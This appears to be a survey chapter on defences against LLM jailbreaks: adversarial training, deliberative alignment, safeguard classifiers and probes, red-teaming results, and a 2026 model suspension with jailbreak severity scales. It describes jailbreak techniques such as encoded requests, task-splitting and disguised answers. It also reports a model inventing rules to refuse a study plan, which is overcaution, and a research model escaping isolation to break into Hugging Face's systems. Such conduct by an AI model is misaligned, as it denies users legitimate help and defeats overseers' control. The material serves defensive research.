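Adversarial training normally searches for prompts that make the model fail. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the search inside the model. Its method treats the network as two parts. The first, $f$, turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the second, $g$, turns those into an answer. Each training step has two stages:

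$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\phi\ \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

The first stage finds a small change $\delta$ to the activations, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible. The second stage trains the model's parameters $\phi$ to give the harmless answer $y$ despite that change. Further training on harmless data helps preserve the model's usefulness.

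The method is appealing because a change to the model's activations can stand in for many prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. But each update requires its own search, which slows training. The method also prepares the model only for changes up to size $\epsilon$, and a real jailbreak may shift the activations further.

### Reasoning over written rules

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching safety rules directly to OpenAI's reasoning models. In ordinary RLHF, developers use the rules to label examples, and the model has to work out the rules from the labels.

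Training starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data. The developers give it prompts together with the relevant rules and record its reasoning and answers. They filter these examples using a reward model that is also given the rules. They then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand, but the method still relies on the reward model to judge them, and that model could have flaws that the trained model learns to exploit.

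OpenAI's main example is an encoded request for help with avoiding the police. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the rules and refuses. In 2023, GPT-4 had answered about a third of the encoded requests in Wei and colleagues' tests. When a model deliberates, its ability to read a code helps it refuse, because it checks the decoded request against the rules.

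In the system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared it with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: no unsafe answer | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic real conversations: no unsafe answer | 94.5% | 98% |
| XSTest: harmless questions answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Text with images: no unsafe answer | 99% | 96% |
| Text with images: harmless requests answered | 48% | 96% |

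In the text-only tests, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers and refused fewer harmless questions. With images, it was slightly less safe but far more useful. The two models differ in more than their safety tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching the rules.

Reasoning before answering takes extra computing time, and it can lead the model to a bad refusal. When OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 100,000 answers to artificial prompts, it flagged 91 cases in which the model had invented a rule and withheld information because of it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application. The model refused because it decided that this would be cheating, although it had no such rule. Visible reasoning can also help attackers. Wang, Tang and colleagues warn in *More Thinking, Less Talking* that it may leak harmful information and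 reveal how a model decides what to refuse.

OpenAI also reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o. One of its four jailbreak tests, StrongREJECT, scored the models against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request, which is stricter than averaging over all of them. But all four tests used known techniques. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that these jailbreaks had essentially been designed for models that don't deliberate. He expected new ones aimed at o1's reasoning, and thought OpenAI was fully aware of the problem.

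### From refusals to safe completions

With all these methods, the model still has to choose between answering and refusing. That choice is awkward for dual-use questions, where the same facts could help a student, a safety officer or an attacker. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI began training for what it calls safe completions, in which the model should give as much help as it safely can, whatever it guesses about the user's intentions.

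*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, whether the model answers directly or offers a safer alternative. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a safe completion would name the products and explain the danger, but would leave out details that help only someone trying to produce a toxic gas. Under the older approach, the model would either answer in full or refuse.

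According to the paper, GPT-5 was safer on dual-use prompts than o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. It was also substantially more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. A refusal-trained model that misjudges a request may give complete instructions, whereas training on severity encourages a model to withhold the worst details even then.

This is close to what Bai and colleagues hoped for in 2022, a model that could explain its objections. But the reward scores each answer separately, and a user can split a dangerous task into innocent questions whose answers are each harmless. The approach might also lengthen answers, because it removes some of the pressure towards brevity that Singhal and colleagues had found in harmlessness data.

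Some researchers prefer to keep the refusal and improve what follows it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, but its own method doesn't change which requests a model refuses.

### What happened when attackers adapted

The evidence for circuit breakers needed revising within weeks. Zou and colleagues had tested them against an attack that changes the numbers representing a prompt inside the model, and the changed numbers don't have to correspond to real words. The attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral and 9.6% against Llama 3, both with circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple improvements to the attack, which then succeeded 100% of the time against both models.

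They had been suspicious because an attacker with unlimited control over those numbers should almost always win, so a low success rate more likely meant a weak attack than a strong defence. Their improved attack also worked every time on three open models without circuit breakers, so the weakness was not unique to this defence.

Zou and colleagues' paper had already called this kind of attack unrealistically strong. Schwinn and Geisler agreed that it was unrealistic for proprietary models, whose internal workings attackers can't reach, and said it mattered mainly for open models. Zou's team had released its code and models and helped with the re-test. Schwinn and Geisler also mentioned that other outside testers were getting past the defence with prompts written by hand, a more worrying result for ordinary use.

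Defences other than circuit breakers had the same problem. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that most of the published defences it re-tested failed once attackers adapted to them.

A test on known attacks measures how many of them still work, but not how hard it is to find a new one, which is what matters once a defence is in use and attackers can study it. In the defenders' own results, Qi and colleagues' first fix worked best against the attack that its training data imitated, and adversarial training made Mistral resist one type of attack but left it open to others. A more informative test gives capable attackers full knowledge of the defence, lets them adapt their methods, and reports how much effort they needed. Qi and colleagues themselves wrote that their methods might not withstand future adaptive attacks.

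Reasoning has the best evidence of a gain that survives such testing, but that evidence is limited. In Zaremba and colleagues' experiments, more reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts that human red-teamers needed but did not stop an automated attacker. Deeper refusals and circuit breakers lack comparable evidence, though they probably still stop many people who copy a known jailbreak and give up when it fails.

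Gains that don't depend on stopping an attacker are more secure, because a new jailbreak doesn't cancel them. These include the drop in o1's refusals of harmless requests with images, the extra help GPT-5 gives on dual-use questions, and the protection against accidental damage from fine-tuning, all of which benefit people who aren't attacking the model.

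## Filters placed around the model (2025–2026)

Safety tuning has to work for every wording of a harmful request, and attackers who could adapt kept finding wordings it didn't cover. Developers can also check the conversation with a separate program. ChatGPT launched with a simple filter of this kind. From 2025, leading companies added much stronger ones for the most dangerous subjects, called safeguard classifiers, which are models that screen prompts or answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

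In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic report that they first fine-tuned models on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. A separate classifier is easier to maintain, because a company can retrain it against a new attack without changing the chat model. A classifier that reads the answer as well as the prompt can also catch harmful content however the prompt was worded.

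The team concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. A jailbreak that works only once is of little use to someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical weapon, because they need correct, detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong.

### From written rules to a filter

The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifier refuses too many harmless questions.

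A language model with no safety tuning then writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase this text and apply known jailbreak techniques to it, so that the classifier is trained on the same content in many forms. The team also uses a language model to generate new attacks, some spread over several turns, and adds harmless text collected from contractors.

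Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer while the chat model is still writing it, since users expect to see text appear immediately. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}(y,\,p_k)$$

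$y$ is 1 if the complete answer of $T$ tokens is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p_k$ is the classifier's estimate of $y$ after $k$ tokens. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ grows as $p_k$ moves away from $y$. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier able to predict ordinary text, which helps it generalise.

At the start of training, $p_k$ is the estimate at token $k$ alone. It gradually becomes the highest estimate at any token up to $k$. This matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold irreversibly ends the answer.

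### Two systems, two kinds of test

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. The team estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

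Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six questions to that standard. No report matched the unguarded model's detail on more than five questions, and no participant did so on more than six across all their reports. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

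The team used the best participant's result to estimate an attacker's chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a long scientific process. If the chance is 60% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all ten steps of a process is 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, so the calculation is only an illustration.

Many of the best reports relied more on weaknesses in the grading than on weaknesses in the filter. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected points, and some participants asked for very long answers, which were more likely to mention those points somewhere. Length bias therefore inflated the attackers' scores, just as it inflates the scores of wordy chat models. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers were much less useful than one would expect from their scores.

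The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product. The team then built a version that required less computation and focused on chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed subjects, more varied training data and new thresholds. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%, even though the attacks included techniques absent from its training. It refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

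Participants spent thousands of hours attacking one system, but the low refusal rate comes from another. When the team replayed a sample of the participants' prompts, the success rate fell from about 14% with safety tuning alone to 2% with an input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. A version built with the improved method let even fewer attacks succeed while refusing about 1.74% of traffic, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat it. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 of them, and it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

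### What a threshold costs

A filter that wrongly blocks 0.38% of harmless requests blocks 3,800 in every million, while a rate of 0.05% means 500. A developer can reduce this number by raising the score at which the filter blocks a request, but more harmful requests then get through.

A hypothetical filter receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Its scores for the harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for the harmful requests follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation but an average of 5.

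| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6,210 | 99.4 |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 97.7 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 93.3 |

At a threshold of 3.0, about 93% of the blocked requests are harmless because harmful ones are so rare. Lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 2.5 blocks six more harmful requests and almost 6,000 more harmless ones.

The lower threshold is easier to justify when attackers keep trying. With a threshold of 3.5, each harmful request has a 6.7% chance of getting through, so someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 75% chance of at least one success. With a threshold of 2.5, that chance falls to 12%. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so both figures are probably too low.

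The better solution is to improve the filter itself. If the harmful requests in the example had an average score of 6, a threshold of 3.5 would still block only 233 harmless requests but would stop 99.4 of the 100 harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues tried to improve their filter this way with a longer list of allowed subjects and more varied data, and their drop in refusals did not come from the threshold alone.

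### Reading the whole exchange

The first design had a gap because the input classifier checked only the prompt and the output classifier only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent text or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The disguises made the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find disguises that weakened the model less.

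Anthropic replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to bypass but cost 50% more to run. To save money, Anthropic had a small classifier screen every exchange and send about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier never refuses anything itself, so its threshold can be low without annoying users. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage for biology checks only whether the conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

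In the final system, a linear probe does the first screening. It calculates a score from the activations that the chat model has already produced while writing:

$$z_t = W^{\top}a_t + b$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe of every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Ball and colleagues' impossibility proof concerned filters much faster than the model and did not rule out safeguards that read the model's internal workings, as a probe does.

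Training a probe on complete exchanges is awkward, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin identically. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position by how strongly the probe indicated harm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

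Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a large penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a heavy weight, which is appropriate because one alarm can end the answer.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weights. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they worked better than either alone.

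The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals per million production requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 |
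| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so much of the difference did not come from the new architecture. The rates are also measured over all traffic, so they presumably include some correct refusals.

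The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited, despite 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Testers found no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. They had found four such jailbreaks for the older design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. But successes were so rare that chance could affect the comparison. If the final system were as weak as the older design, 198,000 independent attempts would still produce one high-risk jailbreak or none about 12% of the time.

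Tests of the two-stage system also show that whether testers find a universal jailbreak depends partly on who they are. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found none, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Every system broken, but with more effort

Such outside testing is a large part of AISI's work. By late 2025, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the forbidden information they extracted was almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. But these jailbreaks had become harder to find. AISI broke one system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while another took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

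The improvement is uneven across subjects and models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies (2025) said that his AISI team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The difference between subjects helps explain why social media can fill with successful jailbreaks of a model that its developer has just described as robust, since the jailbreaks and the developer's claim may concern different subjects.

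Davies acknowledged that the time needed to find a jailbreak is a rough measure, because it depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge. His team's methods had become more sophisticated as the defences improved, so the increase might have been even larger if the team and its methods had stayed the same. But other attackers improve too, and a jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take minutes to copy if someone publishes it.

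*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a later comparison of leading models, measured the effort of finding a universal jailbreak by its cost, which ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. Its testers found none for the two strongest models within the limits of their tests.

### Accounts, access and repair

A filter that checks one conversation at a time misses useful evidence from other conversations. In the earlier example, someone who succeeds on the twentieth attempt has already failed 19 times. A provider that tracks these attempts can investigate the account before or after the success. It can also connect harmless-looking questions from several conversations.

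OpenAI described such measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September before Astra's release. The company judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of their activity. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, the model itself refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving 8.5% for the other safeguards to catch. A filter that independently missed one in 20 of those would let through about 0.4% of all requests, but attackers will look for prompts that defeat both the model and the filter, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

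Access controls restrict who can use a capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists user verification, tiered access and staged release among them. They are particularly useful in cybersecurity, where a defender testing a network and a criminal attacking it may send the same prompt. A filter can't tell the two apart from the prompt alone, but the provider can ask who they are. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI argues that neither vetted access nor restrictions on knowledge would be enough alone, because cybersecurity touches almost every field.

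A reported jailbreak needs a quick fix because others may already be using it. Sharma and colleagues could repair their classifiers quickly by generating new training examples instead of collecting data by hand. OpenAI's plan for Astra includes a response team available at all hours and retests of old jailbreaks to make sure they remain blocked. Quick repairs mean more work for attackers, since a jailbreak that took hours to develop may stop working soon after it is discovered.

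On 18 November 2026, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* how these measures fit together. It groups its protections into the model's own alignment, isolated computing environments, safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring. If one fails, another is meant to prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone in time to intervene. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after one of its research models escaped an isolated environment in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

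OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, when a model's behaviour is least certain. For public use, it relies more on alignment, classifiers and later investigation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, AI agents and human staff search across accounts for people misusing the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, give vetted users access to stronger capabilities.

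Each OpenAI model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and outside parties test the protections on the most capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. OpenAI also investigates failures that caused no harm and discloses them when it considers disclosure possible and appropriate.

Adding layers can also cause more false alarms. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A monitor has more chances to interrupt a task that runs for hours than a single question.

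### What filters cannot fix

A filter covers only the subjects its developer chose. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biological misuse, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Extending the same protection to every subject would be difficult because, for many subjects, a strict filter would block more legitimate uses than it does for biological weapons.

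Filters also have trouble with requests that are harmless in themselves. Some of Sharma and colleagues' participants reworded a dangerous question as an ordinary technical one and received general information that was still relevant. A filter that blocked every such question would also block students and working scientists. Monitoring several conversations together can reveal a suspicious pattern, but not if the person spreads the questions across different companies' models.

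The limits are most severe for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The filter is a separate program, so a person running the model can leave it out. AISI reports that basic techniques also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Account bans do not apply, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. The summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

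A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI saw early evidence that this can work while preserving useful abilities, but it was unclear how precisely the method could target harmful knowledge. Removing data is also less flexible than using a filter, which a company can retrain when a new danger appears.

Even perfect filters on today's leading models would provide only temporary protection, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. Other developers eventually reach the same level, and some will release their models openly or without strong safeguards. AISI calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can use this time to prepare defences that do not depend on a chat model refusing harmful requests.

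## A suspended model, and how developers' safeguards compare (2026)

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to one of the most capable chat models on the market. Its developer, Anthropic, then withdrew the model from all users for 19 days. Researchers could already measure how often an attack worked, but companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a particular jailbreak was.

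### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added safeguard classifiers and other protections to block the most dangerous of those abilities.

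Defenders and attackers often send the same requests, so Anthropic set the classifiers to block many that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

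The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. They had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

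Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and unblocked only one kind of behaviour. It said the jailbreak amounted to a request to find and fix flaws in a particular piece of software, and that the flaws were minor and already known. Testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

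Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it does, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique and does not measure how well the classifier would stop a different one.

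The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

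### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's best evidence is that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. At least eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from Fable 5 that other models did not already provide.

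This is a good argument about the answers in Amazon's report, but a weaker one about the technique, because matching those answers with an older model doesn't show what the technique would have produced on harder software, where Fable 5 might have found flaws that the older models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities. It adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

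Anthropic's first statement mentioned the known flaws but not the exploit code, which it reported in its account of 30 June. The distinction matters because a later Anthropic post on its cybersecurity rules puts the two in different risk categories. Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is low-risk, and Anthropic blocks it only as part of the safety margin. Writing exploits is high-risk, and Anthropic intends to block it until it can better verify who is asking. By those rules, the jailbreak reached something the classifiers were meant to stop, even if the exploit was simple.

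The developer was in effect assessing a flaw in its own product, an arrangement security researchers have complained about more generally. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to people who report jailbreaks, but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in outside testers having more influence.

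### A scale for severity

In response, Anthropic began drafting a common scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
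|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools can do as much | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
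| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the minimum level. The assessor may assign a higher level, for instance if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

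Because the scores are added, high scores on other axes can offset a small capability gain. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A public, easy technique that helps only slightly might score 1, 3, 3 and 3, and a more obscure one that gives expert-level help might score 4, 3, 2 and 1, so both total 10. But if the easy technique's capability gain drops from 1 to 0, its level falls to zero regardless of its other scores. The level therefore depends heavily on whether a jailbreak gives an attacker a slight advantage over existing tools or none.

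Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when the flaw became public, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

If Anthropic is right that other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the June jailbreak would also be CJS-0. A developer invites suspicion when it proposes a scale that rates its own recent incident at zero. Still, the principle is sound, since blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere does little to stop an attacker. Choosing the baseline is difficult. Officials might ask what the technique could unlock with more effort, while a developer might compare only the answers in the report with what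 other models can do. The scale would not settle that disagreement, but it would make clear what the two sides disagree about.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the systems that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Teams use separate systems to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw (EPSS) and to decide how urgently to act (SSVC). Anthropic's scale combines the size of the harm and the ease of an attack in a single number, which is simpler to communicate but doesn't show which of them is mainly responsible for the score.

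In November, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, described it on 10 November as a CVSS-style system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A rating agreed by several companies is harder for any one of them to skew in its own favour, though the Forum's members are themselves AI developers.

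### The same attacks on four models

When capability gain is measured against other available models, one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity of a jailbreak at another. If an attacker can get the same help from a capable rival model with a simple jailbreak, they gain less from breaking Fable 5. In July, FAR.AI measured how much the leading companies' safeguards differed.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves. The rest add supporting material, change the format of the text or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team tested a sample of 1,500 combinations. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced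 red-teamer designed the other 500.

The harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each of these five domains. Half asked for specific technical information that would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose, and the other half were less technical but openly harmful.

Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many runs, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least four moved on to 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least 12 of these moved on to the full 72. An attack that works 80% of the time passes the eight-request screen about 99% of the time, while one that works 10% of the time passes only about 0.5% of the time, so the screen removes most weak attacks early. The team called a jailbreak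 universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

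Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, but more effectively. Across domains, the expert's success rates on these two models closely tracked the random search's, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

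Newer models were not always safer. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, compared with the ten the expert had found on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as before in the other domains. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none in any domain. Timm and colleagues attribute the two companies' results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and they recommend this approach to other developers.

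Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. However, the automatic grader missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified in a validation sample. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since the team did find universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, but grading errors may still have caused the search to miss some.

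The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI are more reliable. People checked 200 randomly chosen answers from those companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successful jailbreaks.

### What a jailbreak costs

For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost in the table is the amount that the team spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower figure, $24, for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and a simple average treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first:

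$$C = \bar c\,\big[K_1 + \bar s\,(K - K_1)\big]\cdot\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot\frac{N_{\mathrm{ind}}}{N_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of a query, and the bracket is the expected number of queries per candidate jailbreak. Every candidate gets a short screen of $K_1 = 8$ queries, and the share that passes, $\bar s$, continues to the full test of $K = 103$ queries in total. If a tenth pass, the average is 17.5 queries instead of 103. $V$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the second factor is roughly the number of candidates the attacker has to try.

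The last factor corrects for similar jailbreaks. Writing $\rho_{uv}$ for the share of techniques that jailbreaks $u$ and $v$ have in common, ignoring any that all candidates use, the effective number of different successes is

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_v w_v\big)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u\,\rho_{uv}\,w_v}$$

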